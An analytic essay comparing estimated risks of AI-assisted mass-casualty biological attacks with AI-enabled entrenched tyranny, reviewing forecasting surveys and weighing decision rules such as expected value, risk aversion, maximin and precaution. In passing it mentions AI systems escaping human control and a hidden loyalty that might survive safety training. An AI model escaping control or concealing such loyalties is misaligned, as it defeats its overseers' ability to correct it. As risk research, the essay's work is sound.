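The oldest survey estimates for attacks come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the probability that disease, whether natural or engineered, would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Bridget Williams and the institute report a median of 1.01 percent among the seven biorisk experts who answered the final survey and 0.012 percent among the superforecasters.

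The experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another on most topics, but the organisers left out extinction by disease in case the written arguments gave someone dangerous ideas. The organisers recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than most biosecurity specialists. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions about the near future, and nobody knows whether it extends to 2100.

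The tournament also shows that history helps little with this question. Most teams put the historical rate of diseases that kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. That rate implies a 20 to 24 percent chance of another by 2100, but most forecasters gave lower estimates because medicine has improved. They had no such rate for attacks by private groups, because no private group has killed even a thousand people with a biological weapon.

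In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The death threshold is the same as for a mass-casualty attack, but a human-caused epidemic could also be an accident.

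Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the participants' forecast should now be 1.5 percent. But those who were years off on the timing may also have been wrong about what passing the test would mean for the risk. If a model can do well on the test and still be of little use to a beginner, 1.5 percent is too high.

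The specialists also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They put the chance of such an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. They lowered this to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell genetic material to check customers and orders.

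Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He bases this on estimates of how many people could cause an epidemic without being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an outbreak would spread. He puts the chance at about 0.15 percent, or about 1.0 percent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. He is 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 0.02 and 1.4 percent without such AI, and between 0.15 and 13 percent with it.

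The summary on GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* web page gives lower figures for the same report, 0.1 and 0.6 percent. These match the median answers of the six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the full version. It is unclear which version is newer, but the difference is small compared with Righetti's ranges. His estimates of motive are much more uncertain. He assumes that, of the people who could cause an epidemic, fewer than one in a million would try in any year. There is no good way to measure such a small fraction, and the risk rises in proportion to it.

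In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the scale of the catastrophic attack. The median expert estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These figures cover every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, including war and AI systems that escape human control, so the chance of a deliberate attack by a small group must be lower.

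The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the general public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security*, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people. That figure is the share of respondents at or above a threshold, not a median estimate.

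### How much AI has helped beginners so far

All these estimates for attacks depend on how much AI helps people who lack the skills, and the evidence is mixed. AI models do well on written tests, and Amodei reported that Anthropic's own measurements suggested a large benefit by mid-2025. But a randomised trial published in 2026 found no clear benefit. In the trial, held in the summer of 2025, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, about half with AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

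Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Models have improved considerably since then, and there seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from mid-2025 AI, but weak evidence about later systems.

The risk depends as much on which people AI helps as on how much it helps them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources. AI that helped only trained scientists would be of little use to him. In Righetti's model, AI coaching increases the number of people able to cause an epidemic from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises less, about sevenfold, because he assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

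### A survey that rates both dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks, including both kinds of danger. The experts gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise them after reading each other's reasons. Assuming no new precautions, they estimated a 21 percent chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, and an 18 percent chance that power centralisation would. With 272 respondents, the gap is well within the margin of error.

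Similar ratings do not mean that the two outcomes are almost equally likely, because the ratings also cover other harms. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm to civilisation such as authoritarian lock-in. A wave of computer crime could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. The power centralisation category includes economic inequality, so its harm could be financial too. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, risks with equal ratings could differ greatly in severity.

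The probabilities also look high compared with those from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts gave at most a one in four chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2031. Saeri's panel gave almost the same chance, over nearly the same period, that weapons and cyberattacks alone would cause a much larger death toll or the same financial loss. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues counted gradual losses and reported means, which a few very high answers raise much more than they raise the medians the institute reported.

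### Putting the estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates and the period each one covers. The last column shows the chance of at least one such event in a century, assuming the yearly chance stays constant.

| Who and when | What they estimated | Period | Estimate | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Arises within 1,000 years | 5% (0.1% to 25% depending on conditions) | 0.5% |
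| 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | Totalitarian regime that entrenches itself | About a century | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Two of eight large democracies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | 25% | Not comparable |
| Survey of AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 32% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | A century | 3.3% | 3.3% |
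| Williams, 2022 tournament: biorisk experts | Extinction from natural or engineered disease | By 2100 | 1.01% | 1.3% |
| Williams, 2022 tournament: superforecasters | The same | By 2100 | 0.012% | 0.015% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test | 26% or 78% |
| Righetti, 2025 | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths caused by up to five people | One year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with AI coaching | 14% or 63% |
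| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 3% or 13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% | 98% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Five years | 21% | 99% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | Five years | 18% | 98% |

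The periods range from one year to a thousand, and the thresholds from 50 deaths to extinction. Converting the periods is simple. If an event has a chance *p* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

A 1.5 percent yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths becomes about 31 percent over 25 years, and a 0.3 percent yearly chance becomes about 7 percent. The expected number of attacks grows without limit as the period lengthens. At 1.5 percent a year, it reaches 1.5 over a century, while the chance of at least one attack is 78 percent.

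Caplan's 5 percent estimate for tyranny becomes about 0.5 percent when converted to a century, which is much closer to 80,000 Hours' 0.3 percent. This agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates are guesses and 80,000 Hours knew Caplan's figure.

The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is unlikely for either danger. Better AI could raise the risk of attacks, and better defences could lower it. The risk of a tyrant taking over may be concentrated in the few years when one country or company is far ahead in AI. In that case, Caplan's 5 percent should not be spread evenly over a thousand years, and most of it might fall in this century.

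Converting between death thresholds is harder because it requires knowing how often a small disaster becomes a large one. Righetti gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an epidemic that takes hold. If one such epidemic in twenty killed more than 10 million people, as the severe attack does, his yearly estimates for an attack that severe would be about 0.0075 percent without AI coaching and 0.05 percent with it. Over a century, that is roughly 0.8 percent and 5 percent. These figures cover only attacks by very small groups, so the total risk would be higher.

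Nobody seems to have published an estimate for tyranny in one country, although it is more plausible than a world regime. A rough estimate can start from the institute's 25 percent. If two large democracies became authoritarian and each was as durable as a monarchy, with a 2 percent chance of failing each year, there would be a 24 percent chance that at least one lasted a century. Multiplying this by 25 percent gives 6 percent. If they were only as durable as the median autocracy, the result would be under half a percent. The calculation assumes rapid AI progress, leaves out China and Russia, and includes governments that never become totalitarian. Still, it suggests that a century of dictatorship in one large country is roughly as likely as a severe attack by a very small group, and the dictatorship is about 29 times as bad in WELLBYs.

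The estimates also allow a rough comparison between the world tyranny and the catastrophic attack. Caplan's and 80,000 Hours' rates imply a 0.2 to 0.4 percent chance of the tyranny by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 2 to 10 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die, which makes that outcome 5 to 43 times as likely as the tyranny. If repression lowers each subject's life satisfaction by one point, the tyranny is 57 times as bad as the attack, so its expected loss is larger across this whole range. If repression lowers it by half a point, the tyranny is only 29 times as bad, and the attack's expected loss is larger at the top of the range.

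Two adjustments would strengthen the case that tyranny has the larger expected loss. The institute's figure includes catastrophes that are not attacks, and the tyranny estimates do not account for rapid AI progress, which would presumably make tyranny more likely too. But both tyranny estimates are so uncertain that a tenfold error in either direction would not be surprising, and a tenfold overestimate would reverse the ranking in much of the range.

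### Why estimates for tyranny are fewer and weaker

Forecasting works best when people can later check the answer. An attack happens on a particular date, and epidemiologists can estimate the deaths, but no one can confirm that a regime is permanent, because it could still end later. Caplan's forecast could take up to two thousand years to settle. Forecasters can predict whether a country will be authoritarian in 2040, but that is weak evidence of whether its government could still be removed in 2140.

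Researchers also have more evidence about the steps that lead to an attack than about those that lead to tyranny. They can study laboratory accidents, past attempts at terrorism and natural epidemics, and AI companies regularly test how much their models know about biology. There are many records of coups and dictatorships, but none of a regime whose army and police were machines. Researchers could test some of the steps toward tyranny, for example by measuring how readily AI models obey unlawful orders or checking whether a hidden loyalty survives safety training. None of the published probabilities uses results from such tests.

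Few people have tried to make better estimates. When 80,000 Hours wrote its profile, it did not know of anyone who worked only on stable totalitarianism. Many more people specialized in mass-casualty attacks, which is why a survey could recruit 46 of them.

More effort would probably improve the tyranny estimates, but they could follow Righetti's method only so closely. He multiplies a tiny rate of malice by a very large number of people, so one unusual person hardly changes the result. Only a few dozen people may ever be in a position to seize power with advanced AI. An average rate is much less useful for such a small group, because the outcome could depend on the character of whoever happens to run a particular government or company.

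## Decision rules for unlikely but permanent losses

A government usually has to choose a policy before anyone can improve estimates this weak. Its choice then depends partly on its decision rule, the method it uses to combine the severity and likelihood of outcomes. Decision rules differ most in how they treat a small chance of a very large loss, such as a lock-in.

An invented example shows how much the choice of decision rule matters. A country has to decide who may use the strongest AI models. Under dispersed control, thousands of companies, universities and private people have them, with a 0.5 percent chance of an entrenched tyranny and a 20 percent chance of a mass-casualty attack. Under central control, only a few licensed organisations have them, with a 2 percent chance of tyranny and a 5 percent chance of an attack. At most one of the two happens. An attack has a severity of 1 and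 a tyranny has a severity of *L*, so *L* is the severity ratio.

Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to a danger depends partly on how severe the uncertainty is. People may have numerical probabilities, know only which outcome is more likely, or not know even that. Each of the rules below suits a different degree of uncertainty.

### Expected value

The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the smallest expected loss. Dispersed control has an expected loss of 0.005*L* + 0.20, and central control has one of 0.02*L* + 0.05. Central control is better when

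0.02*L* + 0.05 < 0.005*L* + 0.20,

which means *L* < 10. Central control removes 15 percentage points of attack risk and adds 1.5 points of tyranny risk, so the two policies are equally good when tyranny is ten times as bad as an attack.

The most likely result under either policy is that neither disaster happens, but that isn't a reason to ignore them. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), an early workshop draft, compares such choices to fire insurance, which people sensibly buy without believing their house will burn down next year. *A small chance of disaster* (Broome 2013) argues that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, and that to know whether it is, we have to make a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

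Measured in WELLBYs, with a loss of one point per subject, the world tyranny was 57 times as bad as the catastrophic attack. With *L* at 57, dispersed control is clearly better, with an expected loss of about 0.5 compared with 1.2 for central control. Tyranny accounts for 96 percent of central control's expected loss, though it happens only one time in fifty. But the one-country tyranny was only about a third as bad as the catastrophic attack, and at that ratio central control is clearly better.

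### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Many people would not choose by expected value alone. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of someone choosing between law school and music school. She has a 10 percent chance of success as a musician, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 99 percent chance of success as a lawyer, which would be worth 1. Failure at either is worth nothing. Music has the higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99, but she has only one life and may reasonably prefer the career in which she is almost certain to succeed.

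The philosopher Buchak allows for this preference with a risk function, *r*(*p*), which sets how much weight a person gives to the best share *p* of the possible outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², good outcomes count for less, so law scores 0.98 and music 0.1.

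In the AI example the worst outcome is −*L*. Dispersed control has a 99.5 percent chance of doing better than that, and a 79.5 percent chance of avoiding both disasters. Its value is

−*L* + 0.995² × (*L* − 1) + 0.795² × 1 = −0.00998*L* − 0.358.

Central control has a 98 percent chance of avoiding tyranny and a 93 percent chance of avoiding both disasters, so its value is

−*L* + 0.98² × (*L* − 1) + 0.93² × 1 = −0.0396*L* − 0.0955.

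Central control is better when 0.0296*L* < 0.2625, or when *L* is below about 8.9.

The threshold barely moves because squaring roughly doubles the weight on tyranny under both policies and nearly doubles the weight on an attack. Buchak thinks it is reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half. A risk function close to that limit, *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, lowers the threshold only to about 8.4.

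Risk aversion matters much more when one policy carries most of the danger. In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of a benefit worth 500. Limits on emissions cut the chance of disaster to 1 percent but remove the benefit. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, −25 compared with −100. But with the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the limits are better by a wide margin.

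Buchak also observes that attitudes to risk matter less when people repeat a gamble many times, because the results average out. This can happen with attacks that a society recovers from, but not with permanent tyranny. If the country faced the same choice at the same odds ten times, dispersed control would lead on average to about two attacks, with a 5 percent chance of tyranny, and central control to about half an attack, with an 18 percent chance. Someone averse to risk therefore has more reason to worry about tyranny than the single choice suggests.

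### When the probabilities are only ranges

Both calculations need exact probabilities, which nobody has. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, and many people dislike it. The usual illustration, from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds an unknown mixture of the two. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the mixture can explain this, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance of being drawn from the unknown urn.

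Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) describes a rule that fits such preferences. The person considers a set of plausible probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under each of them, and judges the option by its lowest result. If the unknown urn might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either colour has a worst plausible chance of 30 percent, so the person prefers the known urn.

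Suppose the country's advisers can give only ranges.

| Policy | Chance of tyranny | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed control | 0.1 to 1 percent | 10 to 30 percent |
| Central control | 0.5 to 5 percent | 2 to 8 percent |

The worst plausible case for each policy is the top of both its ranges. Central control is better when

0.05*L* + 0.08 < 0.01*L* + 0.30,

or when *L* is below 5.5.

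The threshold falls from 10 partly because the ranges extend further above the original figures than below them. This is especially true for tyranny under central control, where the original figure was 2 percent and the range runs up to 5 percent. Using the middle of every range would give a threshold of about 6.8. Judging by the worst case accounts for the rest of the fall.

A stricter test is whether one policy is better under every plausible set of probabilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice that passes this test objectively rational, and one that is better only in the worst case subjectively rational. Suppose that whatever makes tyranny or attacks more likely under one policy also does so under the other, so that each risk rises from the bottom of its range to the top under both policies together. Central control then adds between 0.4 and 4 percentage points of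 tyranny risk and removes between 8 and 22 points of attack risk. Central control passes the test only if *L* is below 2, and dispersed control passes only if *L* is above 55. Between those values, neither policy passes. Even the world tyranny, at 57 times the catastrophic attack, is only just above 55.

### When there are no probabilities at all

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. People use it when they have no probabilities, because it requires none. But tyranny is possible under both policies, so they have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

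In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with the weight reflecting the chooser's optimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant it for cases where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. This rule doesn't help either, because both policies also have the same best outcome, in which neither disaster happens. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis showed that, when people know only which outcomes are possible, any rule that satisfies two natural conditions depends only on the extreme outcomes, so no such rule can favor one policy over the other. To choose, the government needs at least some idea of which policy makes tyranny more likely.

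Treating tyranny as infinitely bad leads to the same deadlock. Half a percent of infinity and 2 percent of infinity are both infinite, so the two expected losses are equal. Someone who puts freedom absolutely first can avoid this by choosing whichever policy makes tyranny less likely and using the risk of attack only to break ties. But that rule requires choosing a 1.999 percent chance of tyranny with a certain attack over a 2 percent chance of tyranny with no attack, a trade few people would accept.

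### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Kavka devised his disaster avoidance principle for the Cold War choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of Soviet domination. He thought neither expected value nor maximin could plausibly settle such a choice. Under the principle, the chooser picks the option with the lowest total probability of disaster. Kavka considered war the worse of the two disasters, and concluded that a utilitarian could accept nuclear deterrence.

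In the AI example, the result depends on what counts as a disaster. If both tyranny and an attack count, dispersed control has a 20.5 percent chance of disaster and central control has a 7 percent chance, so central control wins. If only tyranny counts, the chance is 0.5 percent under dispersed control and 2 percent under central control, so dispersed control wins.

Kavka's principle requires only the order of the probabilities, which people often know even when they don't know the figures. But it ignores how much worse one disaster is than another. Suppose tyranny and an attack both count as disasters, and tyranny is a thousand times as bad. The principle still favours central control, even though central control has about four times the expected loss. The principle makes sense only when the two disasters are roughly similar in severity, and people disagree about whether they are.

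A cut-off for disasters lets a single extra death reverse the policy, as does the threshold that Nozick's defenders propose. Buchak makes the same complaint about precautionary principles, which depend on deciding whether a harm is "serious".

### Precaution against two dangers

Under weak forms of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to delay precautions. Strong forms require anyone who cannot rule out a serious harm to act to prevent it. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the 1992 Earth Summit, applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The phrase covers both an attack that kills 10 million people, which is serious, and a lock-in, which may be irreversible.

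The strong form requires contradictory policies here. A government that cannot rule out an attack must restrict the models, and a government that cannot rule out a lock-in must not let a few organisations control them. The principle gives a clear answer only if someone ignores one of the two dangers.

This problem also arises in environmental policy. Rendall cites the philosopher Neil Manson's example of cuts in carbon emissions that cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist regimes and a nuclear war. Rendall replies that almost anything could conceivably end in catastrophe, but that we usually have no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Climate change is different because higher emissions make disaster more likely through a well-understood mechanism. That is a good reply to Manson, but it doesn't help here, because both policies could lead to disaster through a plausible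 mechanism.

Giving priority to avoiding irreversible harm would favour dispersed control, and the value of keeping options open supports that priority. The government would still have to decide how much extra risk of attack to accept, because an attack could also cause a permanent collapse.

Precautionary principles have a deeper problem with trade-offs. A government that always chose the lower risk of catastrophe would have to give up hospitals and schools to reduce that risk by one in a trillion. Martin Peterson proved that certain precise versions of the principle conflict with other widely accepted principles of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases with no usable probabilities or with values that cannot be compared, which defenders of precaution had thought were exempt. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves similar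 results, which illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

The table gives the verdict of each rule in the example.

| Rule | What the chooser has to know | When central control is better |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Exact probabilities and *L* | *L* below 10 |
| Buchak, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Exact probabilities, *L* and an attitude to risk | *L* below 8.9 |
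| Buchak, *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5 | The same | *L* below 8.4 |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Ranges of probability and *L* | *L* below 5.5 |
| Maximin | Only the possible outcomes | Cannot choose |
| Kavka, both outcomes are disasters | Which policy makes disaster less likely | Always |
| Kavka, only tyranny is a disaster | The same | Never |
| Strong precautionary principle | Only which harms are possible | Neither policy is allowed |

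The rules that use *L* give different answers only if *L* is between 5.5 and 10. For the one-country tyranny and the severe attack, *L* falls in that range if repression lowers each subject's life satisfaction by about 0.2 to 0.35 points. Most survey-based estimates of that loss ran from 0.05 to 0.33 points, so *L* could well be in the range. If a harsh regime lowers life satisfaction by one point, which is a guess, *L* is about 29, and expected value, Buchak's rule and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule all favour dispersed control.

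### Risk aversion on behalf of other people

When a government gambles, it risks other people's lives, unlike a person who gambles with her own career. Buchak argues that anyone choosing for others should assume those people are as risk-averse as a reasonable person can be, unless there is evidence otherwise. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Buchak thinks the rule applies especially to future people, whose attitudes to risk we cannot know. She admits that she cannot explain why caution should be the default.

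Unlike the carpool, the AI example has no safe option, since either policy exposes people to a grave risk that they might have refused. The people at risk are also different. The catastrophic attack kills one person in ten, so under dispersed control a person alive now has a 2 percent chance of dying in the attack and a 0.5 percent chance of living under tyranny. Under central control the two chances are reversed. Anyone alive now who would rather live under the regime than be killed should therefore prefer central control for their own sake, however cautious they are.

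People born much later face a different choice. An attack from which the world recovers does them little harm, while a lasting regime would govern their whole lives, so they do better under dispersed control. Their attitude to risk doesn't matter either. The government's decision depends on how much weight it gives to each group, and telling it to be cautious on everyone's behalf doesn't determine those weights. Buchak would give future people's preferences at least equal weight when future people are more numerous and have more at stake, as they would under a thousand-year regime.

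Risk aversion also has an alarming consequence for anyone who thinks some regimes are worse than extinction. In the earlier figures, a thousand years of freedom was worth 40 trillion WELLBYs and a thousand years of terror was worth −8 trillion. Suppose these are the only two possible futures and extinction is worth zero. By expected value, humanity's survival is better than extinction if the chance of freedom is above 17 percent. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the chance has to be above 41 percent. A risk-averse person could therefore prefer extinction even if the chance of freedom were one in three. Most people would find this unacceptable, which is a reason to doubt that anyone should be very risk-averse about humanity as a whole.

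### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a regime could last a million years, *L* might be in the tens of thousands or more, and a tiny chance of such a regime would outweigh almost anything else, even the 800 million certain deaths in the earlier comparison.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change, arguing that a small chance of ten or twenty degrees of warming might justifiably dominate the cost-benefit analysis. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that this reasoning would leave us overwhelmed by anxiety about an endless list of infinitely bad possibilities. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant only that the losses could be extremely large, not infinite. As long as losses are finite, probabilities still matter, and a far-fetched danger counts for much less than a well-understood one.

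One way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating a decision is to ignore those below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a far lower one.

Under Buffon's threshold, whether the risk of tyranny counts depends on which estimate we use. The earlier 80,000 Hours estimate of about 1 in 30,000 would be ignored, and the later one of about 0.3 percent would count in full. The result also depends on the length of time we consider. A risk of 0.3 percent a century is about 1 in 33,000 a year, so a government that reviewed its policy every year could ignore a danger that it would have to take seriously if it planned for a century. This is a serious defect, because a lock-in could come about through many small decisions that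 each add a negligible risk. A threshold as low as Monton's would avoid the problem in practice, but it would exclude almost none of the risks that people have estimated.

Rejecting thresholds also has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. Their argument applies to harms as well as gains. Most people would think a 99 percent chance of something a thousand times as bad as an attack is worse than the certainty of that attack. If each further step multiplies the harm by a thousand and cuts the probability by one percent of its current value, the chance is one in a billion after about 2,060 steps.

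If each step makes the prospect worse, then a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomically large harm is worse than a certain attack. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept such conclusions reckless. Theories they call timid imply that, at some step, a slightly lower probability outweighs any increase in the harm. The only other way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

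The smallest probability in the invented example is 1 in 1,000, which is far from these extremes. Recklessness becomes a problem when someone defends central or dispersed control by pointing to a regime that lasts millions of years. When the chance is below about one in a million, such arguments should probably count for little, because errors in estimating the chance are likely to be larger than the chance itself. This is a judgement about how reliable the estimates are, not a principle that small chances don't matter, and better evidence could overturn it.

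### Guesses about guesses

The ranges in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule are meant to express ignorance, but somebody has to choose their limits. In the example, the worst plausible chance of tyranny under central control was 5 percent. If advisers lowered it to 3 percent and changed nothing else, the threshold would rise from 5.5 to 11, above the expected-value threshold. If they raised it to 10 percent, the threshold would fall to 2.4. A government could therefore get almost any answer it wanted by adjusting one number that nobody can check.

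The rule also makes whichever danger researchers have studied least look worse. At present that is lock-in, so an honest range for its probability is wide, with a high upper end. More research might narrow the range and make central control look better, even if the best guess stayed the same. Some extra caution about a poorly understood and permanent danger is reasonable, but a range can be wide just because little research has been done.

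Relying on exact probabilities is no safer. Lowering the chance of tyranny under central control from 2 to 1 percent raises the expected-value threshold from 10 to 30, and raising it from 2 to 4 percent lowers the threshold to about 4.3. Experts' answers can also be unstable. Shulman and Thornley note that machine-learning researchers' forecasts in one survey changed implausibly when the question was slightly reworded.

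Shulman and Thornley argue that their case for spending more to prevent catastrophes survives errors in risk estimates, because it often holds as long as the risk exceeds some low value. A government can use that reasoning to justify precautions against attacks and against tyranny separately, but not to choose between central and dispersed control. That choice depends on how much one risk rises for each point the other falls. If the government's estimate of the tyranny risk added by central control is three times too high, its estimate of how much worse than an attack tyranny must be to justify dispersed control will be three times too low.

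## How each outcome raises the risk of the other

An attack can give a government a motive to rule by force and public support for doing so, and a tyranny can cause mass death through secret weapons, hidden epidemics or hunger. The full severity of either outcome therefore includes some of the harm from the other. The example of dispersed and central control leaves out this overlap because it allows at most one of the two disasters to happen.

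### Emergency powers after disasters

Nobody died when fire gutted the Reichstag, Germany's parliament building, in February 1933. Hitler's government blamed the communists, and by the next day it had suspended free speech, free assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. Germans did not get these rights back until the regime fell. The fire led to this because a man who wanted a dictatorship was already chancellor, so the size of a disaster is a poor guide to its political effects.

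Governments often give emergency powers back, though seldom all at once. Britain detained people without trial and issued compulsory identity cards during the Second World War. It freed the detainees by the end of the war but kept the cards until 1952. France declared a state of emergency after attackers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, and ended it two years later, once parliament had moved some of the new police powers into ordinary law.

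In El Salvador, frightened voters helped keep emergency powers in place. President Nayib Bukele's government declared an emergency in March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature renewed it every month, and the police jailed tens of thousands of people. Murders fell steeply, voters re-elected Bukele by a wide margin in 2024, and in 2025 his allies abolished presidential term limits.

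A broader study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, so the emergency itself probably causes only part of the increase.

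The COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more people than the severe attack would, tested nearly every government at once. Early on, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) judged that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) then tracked 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. Only 13 governments committed no violations of democratic standards, and 98 placed major limits on the media. But the number committing major violations overall fell from 37 in the first months to 19 a year later, and the average violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18. *Pandemic Backsliding* concluded that the worst fears had not come true, though many countries still had emergency measures with no end date.

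Elections recovered in a similar way. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, mostly in the first few months, and held about twice as many on schedule.

The courts made a large difference. Lesotho's prime minister shut parliament in March 2020, and the High Court overturned the closure in April. Malawi's courts struck down a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. El Salvador's courts ruled against Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests, but he defied them, and in May 2021 he organised a purge of the judges. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites a study which found that backsliding was less likely in countries with a stronger rule of law, and others showing that the pandemic made existing decline worse in El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India and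 Indonesia.

This record is encouraging about disasters in general but is weaker evidence about attacks. A pandemic ends visibly, and the case for a lockdown ends with it. After an attack, people fear a hidden enemy who might strike again, and a government can always claim the enemy is still out there. The surveillance people would demand would also be more useful to a tyrant than restaurant closures. No democracy has faced an attack that killed 100,000 of its people, so any estimate of the political effect is an extrapolation.

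### How a tyranny could cause mass death

The Soviet Union, a totalitarian state, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. By contrast, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed nobody with its biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

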